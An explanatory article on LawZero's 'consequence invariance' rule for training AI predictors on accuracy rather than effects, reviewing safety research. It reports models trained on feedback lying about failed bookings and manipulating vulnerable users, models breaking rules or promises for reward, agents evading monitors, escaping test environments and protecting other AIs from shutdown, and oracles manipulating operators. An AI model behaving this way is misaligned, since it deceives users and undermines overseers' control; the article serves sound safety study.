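# Consequence invariance: training AI on the accuracy of its predictions and not on their effects

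## What does it mean to train a model on accuracy alone?

Consequence invariance is a rule for training AI systems that make predictions. Under the rule, developers may score a model on how accurate its predictions are, but never on the effects those predictions have on the world. Researchers at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named the rule in 2026. It is part of their design for a system called the Scientist AI, which they hope will understand the world well without having goals of its own.

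Predictions can change what people do. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money. If a system's training favoured some of those reactions over others, the system could learn to skew its predictions to produce them, even though nobody had asked it to. Consequence invariance is meant to keep that pressure out of training. Whether it succeeds depends on what enters the training and on what "accuracy" means for a system that answers in probabilities.

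### Parameters, loss and updates

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a question and returns an output, which for a predictor is a probability. For example, the question might be whether it rained in Montreal on a certain day, given the instrument readings from the evening before, and the output might be 0.5.

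The parameters start out random, so the first answers are useless. Engineers choose a loss, a formula that measures how bad an output was. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what the record shows, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rained, the answer 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. A program works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and shifts it slightly that way. After this update, the answer to the same question might be 0.52, with a loss of about 0.23. Over a very large number of examples and updates, the network learns to produce outputs with a low loss.

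The loss in this procedure can measure anything engineers can turn into a number, not only accuracy. It could measure agreement with a record, a rater's approval, or the profit a shop made after following the model's advice. Such measures can also influence the model less visibly, when engineers choose which of the copies saved during training, called checkpoints, to release. If they pick the checkpoint whose answers led to the happiest customers, customer happiness has shaped the model without appearing in the loss.

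Developers of today's leading models use both accuracy-like and outcome-like signals. As Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), they first train a network to imitate what people have written, then adjust it by trial and error so that behaviour judged good becomes more likely. Consequence invariance mainly concerns the trial-and-error stage. Imitation has its own problems, which the LawZero design tries to handle by changing the training data.

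### How to score a probability

It either rains or it doesn't, so a forecast of 70% never matches the outcome exactly. Forecasters therefore use a proper scoring rule, under which they get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. One such rule is the squared gap from the rain example, called the Brier score after Glenn Brier, the American weather forecaster who proposed it in 1950. A lower Brier score is better.

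Say the true chance of rain is $p$ and the forecaster reports $r$. With probability $p$ it rains and the squared error is $(1-r)^2$; otherwise it is $r^2$. The expected error is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when $r = p$ and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected error. If the true chance of rain is 70%, reporting 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 and reporting 0.9 has 0.25. Reporting 0.9 gives a smaller error on rainy days (0.01 against 0.09), but the larger error on dry days (0.81 against 0.49) outweighs this.

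Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between report and outcome, the best report at a true chance of 70% would be 100%, with an average penalty of 0.30 against 0.42 for the honest answer. If the trainers kept the Brier score but counted errors on rainy days twice, perhaps because missing a storm is embarrassing, the best report would be about 82%. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the LawZero design, uses a similar case to mark where neutral prediction ends. It argues that a classifier trained on the ordinary logarithmic score has no goal, but that one whose trainers artificially put double weight on one class does have a preference.

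The other standard proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers use this score, with its sign reversed, as the loss when they train large language models to predict text.

The same paper is about an unstated assumption in the algebra above, that the report does not change the event. In the calculation, $p$ stayed at 0.7 whether the forecaster reported 0.7 or 0.9. That is reasonable for rain, but it may be false for a share price, because people trade on the forecast. Once $p$ depends on $r$, the best-scoring report can differ from the honest one, and a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty.

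### Prior and posterior

A scoring rule compares predictions with outcomes, but many questions people care about have no recorded outcome yet, such as whether a new drug will turn out to be safe in twenty years. The Scientist AI design therefore uses a different standard, which is the probability that the available evidence supports under Bayes' rule.

The calculation starts from a prior, which gives every theory a weight before any data come in. It then multiplies each weight by the theory's likelihood, the probability the theory gave to the observed data, and rescales the results to add up to one. These new weights are the posterior. For example, suppose a coin is either fair or bent so that it lands heads 80% of the time, with a prior weight of one half on each theory. Three tosses all come up heads. The probability of this is 0.125 for a fair coin and 0.512 for a bent one, so the posterior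 weight on "bent" is 0.512 / (0.125 + 0.512), or about 0.80. The chance of heads on the next toss is the average of the two theories' predictions, weighted by the posterior: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.8, or 74%.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and others' paper on the Scientist AI, proposes a prior that favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. The paper also argues that averaging over theories is safer. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one implies that some action is harmful. An ordinarily trained network can learn only the other explanation and predict almost no risk, without scoring any worse on the existing data. Averaging over the posterior gives weight to both explanations, so the predicted risk stays high enough to notice.

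No computer can do this sum over every theory that can be put into words, so a neural network has to approximate the result. The main technical paper on the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires a loss that is zero when every answer equals the posterior probability and positive otherwise, but does not prescribe a particular one. "Accuracy" here means closeness to what a fixed body of data supports, given the prior, which can differ from the truth.

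### The rule in words

Fornasiere and colleagues require that the predictor, and each update to it, be "invariant to any choice of utility function over downstream effects of predictions". A utility function puts a number on how desirable an outcome is, and downstream effects are whatever happens in the world because someone released a prediction. Every update must therefore be the same whatever one prefers among those effects. They do this by cutting off any training signal that carries information about the effects. If the training procedure cannot evaluate whether an answer led to good or bad results, it cannot train the network to favour the good ones.

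Suppose a television station pays one weather forecaster by Brier score, and an umbrella maker pays another a share of its sales. Both forecasters conclude that the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%. The first reports 30%, since reporting 90% would raise the expected error from 0.21 to 0.57. The second earns more by reporting 90%. If a sunglasses maker takes over the second contract, that forecaster starts understating the chance of rain instead of overstating it, although the weather hasn't changed. The first forecaster still reports 30%, because reports paid for by Brier score are invariant to changes in preferences about what the public buys.

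The comparison is imperfect, because a human forecaster on a Brier contract might privately own shares in the umbrella company. Fornasiere and colleagues answer that a network with random parameters has no coherent goals, so the danger comes from what training adds. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether a network could accidentally acquire an interest in outcomes during training, like the forecaster's shares.

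### Predicting consequences and being selected for them

A predictor trained under this rule can still model the effects of its answers, and most of the design depends on its ability to do so.

A shopkeeper might ask the forecaster on the Brier contract how many umbrellas the town will buy if tomorrow's bulletin gives a 90% chance of rain. The forecaster can work out a good answer from years of old bulletins and sales figures, and an employer can check the forecaster's method against the same records. The answer concerns the effects of the forecaster's own bulletins, but the forecaster's pay still does not depend on how many umbrellas anyone buys.

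Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction. Training may teach the predictor to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of releasing one of its own answers. In fact, they require the predictor to be able to estimate how likely an event is if the system has released a particular probability in reply to a particular question, because the system will need such estimates to judge whether giving out an answer is dangerous. But trainers may not select a predictor because releasing its answers would make some outcome more or less likely.

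They also specify where in training the prohibition applies. It covers the loss, the update step and the choice among checkpoints, and it covers effects that somebody merely predicts or desires as well as effects that have really occurred. In one respect they ask for less than the March overview did. They impose invariance on the training process and not on the predictor at every moment, since a half-trained network makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly fail. (They also turn the rule into a precise mathematical condition, which uses symmetries between possible futures.)

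The rule also excludes some training that scores only accuracy. Suppose engineers release a predictor, wait a month, measure the errors in its forecasts, and use those errors to update it. The errors depend partly on what people did after reading the forecasts, so the predictions' effects influence training. Engineers may record what happened and include it as ordinary evidence in a larger dataset for a later training run, but the data must stay fixed within each run. Training on accuracy alone therefore means scoring the predictor against records that its answers in that run could not have influenced.

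In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio put this as two conditions. During training, the AI should have no two-way interaction with the rest of the world. It should also not anticipate any such interaction, because an AI that models the world could work out that biased predictions now would reduce its errors later, for instance by persuading its engineers to give it more computing power.

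### Where the name comes from

The term "consequence invariance" seems to appear first in the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, dated 12 March 2026. Bengio did not use it in that talk. The idea is at least a year older than the overview. In a passage on isolating the training objective from the real world, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts an agent that alters its surroundings to collect more reward with a model that alters only its own parameters to fit a static dataset.

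*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and others, discusses an older concept that is easy to confuse with consequence invariance, called "consequence-blindness". A consequence-blind predictor never takes into account the influence of its own predictions when it estimates how likely they are to come true. The paper calls the concept somewhat nebulous and leaves it unclear whether realistic training would favour such a predictor. Consequence-blindness describes what a finished model takes into account, while the LawZero rule chiefly constrains how developers train one, so a predictor can satisfy the rule and still forecast its own influence in detail. The LawZero rule is also more tractable, because developers write the training code and can at least try to keep the effects of predictions out of the training signal, whereas they have little control over the reasoning a network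 ends up with.

### The Scientist AI, "disinterested" and "honest"

In the full design, software first rewrites the raw training material in a step called contextualization. A sentence from a web page becomes a record that a certain source made a certain claim, and only measurements, computed results and proofs are entered as plain facts. The predictor trains on these records and learns to estimate the posterior probability that any given true-or-false statement is true. A scaffold of ordinary program code selects what to ask the predictor and which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold can run a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a named harm and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The design thus separates predicting from selecting, and choices based on consequences are made after training, in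 code that people can read. Much of the design is still a plan. For example, Bengio and colleagues list the requirements that contextualization must meet but don't supply an algorithm for it.

LawZero calls the predictor "disinterested" and "honest", using both words more narrowly than in everyday speech. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), "disinterested" means that the system has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. LawZero's favourite comparison is with the laws of physics, which make an apple fall the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree.

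An honest predictor is calibrated and non-strategic. A calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. A non-strategic one does not adjust its answers to bring about particular effects; in the Scientist AI, the prior, the data and the kind of model are together supposed to determine the output. An honest predictor can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or a set of theories that leaves out the correct one, and that computing power limits how well the network approximates the posterior. If the records cover a drug's short trials but not the damage it does after ten years, an honest predictor may well report that the drug is probably safe. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument concerns a predictor whose errors, over many answers, push in the direction of some outcome, and does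 not cover harm from isolated mistakes like this one.

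## How does this differ from reinforcement learning on outcomes?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs more likely when what follows them earns a high reward. The arithmetic is almost the same as for training on a record, since both methods adjust the parameters to make a particular output more likely. They differ in where that output comes from and in one number that multiplies the parameter change.

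### The two updates side by side

In supervised prediction, the training data contain a question $x$ and a recorded answer $y$. A network with parameters $\theta$ gives that answer the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change that raises the logarithm of the probability fastest. Every update makes the recorded answer more probable.

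Policy-gradient learning, the basic form of reinforcement learning for language models, starts from an output $o$ that the model has produced itself. The output goes to a user or into a computer system, something happens, and the trainers measure a reward $R$. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid x).$$

Suppose someone asks whether their plan for a café will make money, and the model can give an honest answer, "probably not", or a flattering one, "it will be a hit". A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the honest answer to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at 0, so each answer has a probability of 50%. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is +0.5 for the honest answer and −0.5 for the flattering one. The step size is 1 for simplicity.

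A trainer who works from records picks the plan for a café that later closed at a loss, so the recorded answer is the honest one. The update adds 0.5 to $\theta$, which raises the probability of the honest answer from 50% to 62%.

A trainer who works from outcomes lets the model answer and then measures how satisfied the customer is. Honesty earns 0.4 and flattery earns 0.9. When the model happens to answer honestly, $\theta$ rises by 0.2, and when it flatters, $\theta$ falls by 0.45. On average $\theta$ falls by 0.125, which takes the honest answer down to 47%. After ten such average steps it is at 24%, and after 27 it is below 10%. (Engineers usually subtract the average reward first, which is 0.65 here. The honest answer then counts as −0.25, so it becomes less likely even when the model gives it.)

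If we swap the two rewards so that customers prefer the truth, the outcome trainer's average update changes sign and strengthens the honest answer. The record trainer's update stays the same because it doesn't include the reward. This is the simplest form of the invariance that the LawZero rule requires.

Supervised training does not guarantee honesty, though. If the record consists of letters from consultants who flattered their clients, then $y$ is the flattering answer, and training makes the model more likely to give it. The LawZero design relies on contextualization to deal with this, recording each letter as something a consultant wrote.

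The policy-gradient formula doesn't cause the flattery either. If the trainers set $R$ to 1 when the model's output matches the record and to 0 otherwise, the average update is $p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. This points in the same direction as the supervised update but is smaller, so reinforcement learning with this reward also strengthens the honest answer.

### Which training methods let consequences in?

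Real training methods can be hard to classify by name. It is more useful to check whether the effects of a model's output can change its training update. If they can, the method is not consequence-invariant.

| Training method | What the update depends on | Do the outputs' effects enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on fixed text | The next word in a stored document | No |
| Reinforcement learning on maths problems | Agreement with an answer key | No |
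| Reinforcement learning on forecasting questions already resolved | A proper score against the known answer | No |
| Reinforcement learning on software tasks | The state of a computer after the model has acted | Yes |
| Human feedback from paid raters | A rater's approval, or an estimate of it | Yes |
| Live user feedback | Users' reactions to the answers they received | Yes |

Maths problems and software tasks are both used in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with a key that the model cannot alter. For a software task, the model runs commands and edits files before the program checks the result, so the reward depends on the effects of the model's actions, even if those effects never leave a test machine. Bengio treats these as separate kinds of training, one in which a model learns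 to reason and an "agentic" one in which it learns to act.

Training on human feedback also rewards a model for its effects, though less obviously. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model trains on the reward model's scores. Usually no person reads the answers during this last stage, but the LawZero rule also covers predicted effects, and a reward model's score is a prediction of how a reader will react. Bengio and colleagues describe the method as rewarding outputs for "their downstream effects on evaluator preferences".

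Training on live user feedback is the clearest violation of consequence invariance. Companies also find it attractive, because thumbs-up data cost nothing and satisfied users come back. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out a further difference from paid rating. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But it often knows a good deal about the user it is talking to, so it can learn tricks that work on that kind of user.

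Forecasting shows most clearly that the source of the reward matters more than the algorithm. Suppose a developer collects questions that have already resolved, such as whether a central bank raised interest rates in a certain month. The model, which has seen no data from after that month, reasons about the question and states a probability. The developer rewards it according to the Brier score and applies a policy-gradient update. This is reinforcement learning, but the reward depends only on the stated probability and on a fact that was settled before training began, so the forecast's effects cannot influence the update.

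If the developer instead published forecasts on open questions and gave the rewards once the answers were known, the forecasts' consequences would influence the rewards, even with the same algorithm and scoring rule. The same would be true of resolved questions if the developer rewarded the total score over a long series in which early answers affected how hard the later questions were. Fornasiere and colleagues exclude this too, by requiring a "myopic" signal that depends only on the accuracy of the current answer given the data at hand, and by ruling out objectives based on anticipated future performance.

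LawZero does not intend to use this freedom. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, Bengio described the predictor as a system "not trained by reinforcement learning".

### Approval in place of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a method that removes some consequences from the reward and keeps others. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant for agents that take many steps. Such an agent might use an early step to tamper with how a later step will be judged, and overseers might not notice.

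Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward $r_t$ and with all the rewards that come later, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. MONA credits it with its own reward and an approval score $A_t$:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t$$

An overseer sets $A_t$ by judging how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer may take a long time and even consult a prediction market, but must not look at what happened after the agent acted. Agents can therefore learn long plans only if those plans make sense to the overseer in advance.

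In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, so its measured reward was high even though its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs. In another experiment, a simple agent in a grid world could block the camera that recorded its score and then score twice. MONA removed the benefit of blocking the camera, because the second score came too late to count towards that action. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the tampering could return, even with short-sighted updates, if the approval depended on observed outcomes.

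MONA doesn't satisfy consequence invariance. The approval score is an overseer's estimate of whether an action will lead to something good, and both the estimate and the idea of "good" affect the update. In the café example, an approver who scored flattery 0.9 and honesty 0.4 would teach flattery as fast as before. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the incentive to manipulate its approver remains, and they name sycophancy as a problem the method cannot solve. MONA does ensure that training can reward only the manipulation that a single step can accomplish.

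### Selection outside the update

Consequences can also influence a model when no individual training update depends on them, for example when developers keep the checkpoint with the happiest users. Picking one checkpoint out of ten conveys at most about 3.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of ten), which is very little. But if the developers repeat this every month, starting from the previous winner, two years of choices can add up to about 80 bits.

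*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested what this kind of selection can do in systems that change the data they will later receive, such as a news recommender that changes what its readers like. A recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting readers better or by making them more predictable. Its designers usually want only better prediction, and they often assume that their training method cannot teach it to make readers more predictable.

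In the simplest test, a predictor guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best honest guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and is easy to predict. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest guessing has an expected squared error of 2 per round. A manipulative policy of guessing just over 0.5 for one number every round reduces this to about 1.25, because the bad guess adds 0.25 but the other number's error disappears.

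Ordinary gradient training passed this test. Each update depended only on the current round's error, which pulls both guesses towards zero, and the easier round that follows a bad guess didn't affect the gradient. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a standard tuning method that trains many copies in parallel, regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly alters settings such as the step size. A copy that happened to guess above 0.5 now got an easier problem, so it scored better than the others and was copied more often. With large populations, the predictors often failed the test, although neither the loss nor the basic update had changed.

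In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the present round, so it should always have defected. Population-based training again produced cooperation, even with selection after every round.

A common algorithm called Q-learning also led to cooperation, without a population of agents. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the agent's successive moves. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, and those rounds had high rewards. Making the learner short-sighted was therefore not enough, because its earlier outputs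 still shaped the data it learned from. A dataset that stays fixed throughout training, as LawZero requires, also prevents that influence.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Over 20 trials with 20 copies of the recommender each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than training without selection, and it changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Less accurate ones changed their readers less than recommenders trained without selection did. This pattern could make the problem hard to detect early, though the environment was tiny and its designers had built the feedback into it.

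Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among copies of the environment, so that any benefit from changing one copy goes to a different learner. It brought behavior in both simple tests close to normal but did not work in the recommender. They also caution that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences does not give it an incentive to leave them alone, so it can still change them by accident. This applies equally to consequence invariance.

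Predictions can also affect later training when developers retrain on data that earlier predictions helped to create, which the LawZero rule permits between training runs. Bengio and colleagues argue that this does not reward manipulation, because the current run uses only data already collected, so a predictor gains nothing in training by influencing what developers collect next.

That seems right for a single run. Over several runs, it depends on how developers choose the successor. If they train each new predictor from scratch on the larger dataset, the old predictor gains no advantage from its biases. If they instead reuse the old parameters whenever the old forecasts came true, they are doing a slow version of population-based training.

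Retraining can also cause errors. Krueger and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively and they had recovered. If doctors had relied on the model and treated these patients less aggressively, its prediction would have become false. To interpret records of outcomes, a predictor needs information about how people responded to earlier predictions.

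A developer who avoids reinforcement learning may still import the effects of outcome rewards by training on the output of a model that has been through it. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), a teacher model favoured gambles and sometimes made up excuses for them. Three different student models, trained to imitate the teacher's written reasoning and answers, picked up the habit of rationalizing. This could happen even when the training examples contained no rule for the teacher to break. Every update in the experiment used the supervised formula with a recorded $y$.

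### What models have learned from outcome rewards

The café example assumes that flattery earns more than honesty. Williams and colleagues studied what happens when this is true of some users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its makers had already trained to behave safely, and had another language model play the users. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and politics. In each round, the researchers collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trained the model on them.

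Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the reservation software returned an error, and users tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

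The model also learned which users to manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it gave harmful answers to those users and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model. The result is relevant to real users too, because training can produce this behavior even when few of a company's millions of customers are vulnerable.

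Obvious remedies helped less than the researchers had expected. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm but made the model look better on standard tests. The researchers also had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that reservations had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot. When the researchers let the model reason in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified its harmful answers as good for the user.

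The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their scenarios are unrealistic, particularly one in which users followed harmful advice, enjoyed it, and gave better ratings as a result. The experiment shows what training does if enough users reward bad answers, but it doesn't measure how many users would reward them.

More recently, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the automated grader that rewards it. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership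 prefers honesty, and the other set reversed this. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

In a late version of o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, while the copy that had learned that it rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On a set of 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while the models' choices between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. This fits the view that rewards taught the model to attend to their source. The late version's honest behaviour seems to have depended largely on a belief that honesty was rewarded.

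The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This means that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks need not produce a model that seeks reward, but it doesn't overturn the o3 result, because the two models differ in many ways, including their training tasks.

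Training on a reward can also lead a model to break rules even when the reward measures exactly what it is meant to measure. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a set of tasks. In a quarter of them, the model could complete the task within the rules, but breaking a clearly stated rule earned more reward. In one such task, the model could process extra jobs by using more of an outside service than it was permitted to. The extra work was real, so the reward was accurate. After 128 updates, the model broke the rules for extra reward in 97.9% of its attempts at this task.

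Shen's results also support the view that developers can repair outcome rewards without abandoning them. Training with a fixed penalty for any violation raised the share of 32 new tasks that the model completed without a violation from 53.1% to 89.1%, with no loss of useful work. Such a penalty makes following the rules the better strategy whenever it exceeds the extra reward from cheating.

That calculation assumes that the trainers catch every violation, which Shen could arrange because the test environments logged everything. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the more realistic case of an imperfect monitor. Suppose cheating adds 0.5 to the reward, the penalty is 2, and the monitor catches one violation in ten. The expected penalty is 0.2, so cheating still increases the expected reward. The monitor would have to catch more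 than a quarter of violations to make cheating a net loss, and further training can make the agent better at avoiding detection. The resulting arms race is the main reason to prefer a training method in which cheating doesn't increase the reward.

Bengio applies similar reasoning to a series of incidents in 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had ordered. He argues that a system trained by trial and error behaves after training as if it were still being rewarded. It searches for actions likely to reach its goals, and a larger model with more training searches better. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so the system may pursue them even though no one rewarded them directly. Agents with overlapping goals do better by communicating. Bengio therefore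 expects such behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

Bengio offers these as hypotheses, and the incidents do not test them separately. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He found this hard to explain by reward and easy to explain by imitation, since people protect others like themselves. If imitation is the cause, removing outcome rewards would leave part of the problem in place. Bengio also said that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' current fixes will fail, but he argues that even a 1% chance of disaster is too high.

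### What outcome rewards are good for

Outcome-based training also produces much of what makes today's AI systems useful. Agents learn to use software and carry out long tasks largely by trying things and being rewarded for what works. In Shen's experiments, the same training that taught the model to break rules also led it to do more correct work, including on tasks where it had permission for everything it did. A developer who gave up such rewards entirely would lose both the rule-breaking and the extra correct work.

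An AI trained on outcomes can also learn things that no overseer would have thought to approve. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its training rewarded winning, which the rules of Go define perfectly. An approver with ordinary human judgement would have rated the move poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their own method has this drawback, and in early 2025 they advised against using it on the AI systems of that time, whose risks they considered limited.

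It can also be good for a prediction to change the world. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the collision, so the warning makes its own prediction false, as intended. A developer might reasonably choose between two such systems by comparing how many crashes happen with each, but consequence invariance would forbid this.

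The rule restricts training less than a ban on reinforcement learning would. It allows rewards based on answer keys and resolved forecasts, so a model can still learn by trial and error on problems whose answers are already known. It mainly excludes training in which a model acts and learns from the results, which is the kind companies most want for their agents. LawZero plans to recover that ability outside the predictor, with a scaffold that uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal. It is not yet known how well such a system would compete.

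## Why did Bostrom and Armstrong think that an AI which only answers questions could manipulate people?

Long before LawZero existed, researchers considered limiting AI to answering questions as a safety measure, because an AI that acts freely might do great damage. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined this kind of AI, which they called an oracle, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, largely because people would read its answers.

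### From answers to manipulation

The argument depends on the oracle being an agent, meaning a system that has goals and takes whatever action it expects to serve them best. Its builders lock it in a computer with no network connection, so its only actions are the answers it puts on a screen. People read these answers and do things they would not otherwise have done, such as selling a share or building a machine from a blueprint. An agent that understands people can predict these reactions, so it will give whichever answer it expects to serve its goals best, even if that answer misleads people.

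Suppose a city asks its oracle whether to build a second data centre. The city doesn't need one, but the oracle's goals favour having more computers. The oracle estimates that answering "no" gives a 5% chance that the city will buy more computers, while answering "yes" with an alarming forecast of demand gives a 60% chance, so it answers "yes" and includes the forecast.

An oracle could have a harmless goal and still tell such a lie. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that an oracle might seize resources just to answer better. Even if the city's oracle cared only about accuracy, extra computers would help it, so it would have the same reason to lie. Bengio raised a version of this concern in 2025, when he worried that a predictor might persuade its engineers to give it more computing power.

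We can write the argument as a formula. Let $a$ be an answer, $w$ a possible course of events, and $U(w)$ a number for how well those events serve the oracle's goals. The oracle gives the answer with the highest value of

$$\sum_w P(w \mid a)\,U(w).$$

The oracle has an incentive to mislead only if two conditions hold. The probabilities $P(w \mid a)$ must change with the answer, which they do if people react to it, and $U$ must be higher for some courses of events than for others. If either condition fails, the sum is the same for every answer, and the oracle gains nothing by lying.

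### How much can text achieve?

In computer security, "social engineering" means breaking into a system by deceiving its users. For example, an intruder might phone an employee, pretend to be from the IT department and ask for a password. Armstrong and his co-authors feared that an oracle could become far better at this than any human. Its operators might refuse an open request to connect it to the internet but still follow a series of reasonable-looking recommendations that led to the same result.

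Bostrom and Armstrong cited a set of role-plays as anecdotal evidence. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in text conversations with people who doubted that an AI could persuade them to release it. Each of them played a gatekeeper, who had to keep talking for at least two hours but could win by refusing to release the AI. Yudkowsky persuaded his first two gatekeepers to release it. He later played three more games, with money at stake, and lost two.

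The role-plays are weak evidence about real oracles. There were only five games, and the players had volunteered. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. Releasing an imaginary AI also has much less serious consequences than releasing a real one. The games do count against the claim that a person who has decided not to release an AI will never change their mind.

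Better evidence has since appeared that an AI can manipulate through text alone. The model that Williams and colleagues trained talked simulated users out of their trips. But it learned to do so from users' ratings, so the result is also evidence that training on ratings can produce a tendency to manipulate.

### The controls in the 2012 paper

*Thinking Inside the Box* examines a range of controls and finds weaknesses in all of them. The most obvious control is physical isolation. Keeping an oracle in a sealed room without network connections can stop it from running a factory or copying itself elsewhere. But its answers have to leave the room to be useful, and influencing the people who handle those answers may be easier than breaking through the physical barriers.

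The operators can therefore also restrict the conversation. They can choose questioners who have no authority to release the oracle and limit the form of its answers. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested that it might output only a probability, as LawZero's predictor does. This leaves little room for charm or threats but does not prevent deception, since a false probability can still change a decision. For example, the city might build its data centre because the oracle falsely put the chance of a shortage at 90%.

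Builders could also keep the oracle ignorant, for instance by running it inside a simulated world or withholding data about human psychology. But a very intelligent system might work out the missing facts from what it knew. Knowing less about people would also make it less helpful with questions about medicine, economics or politics.

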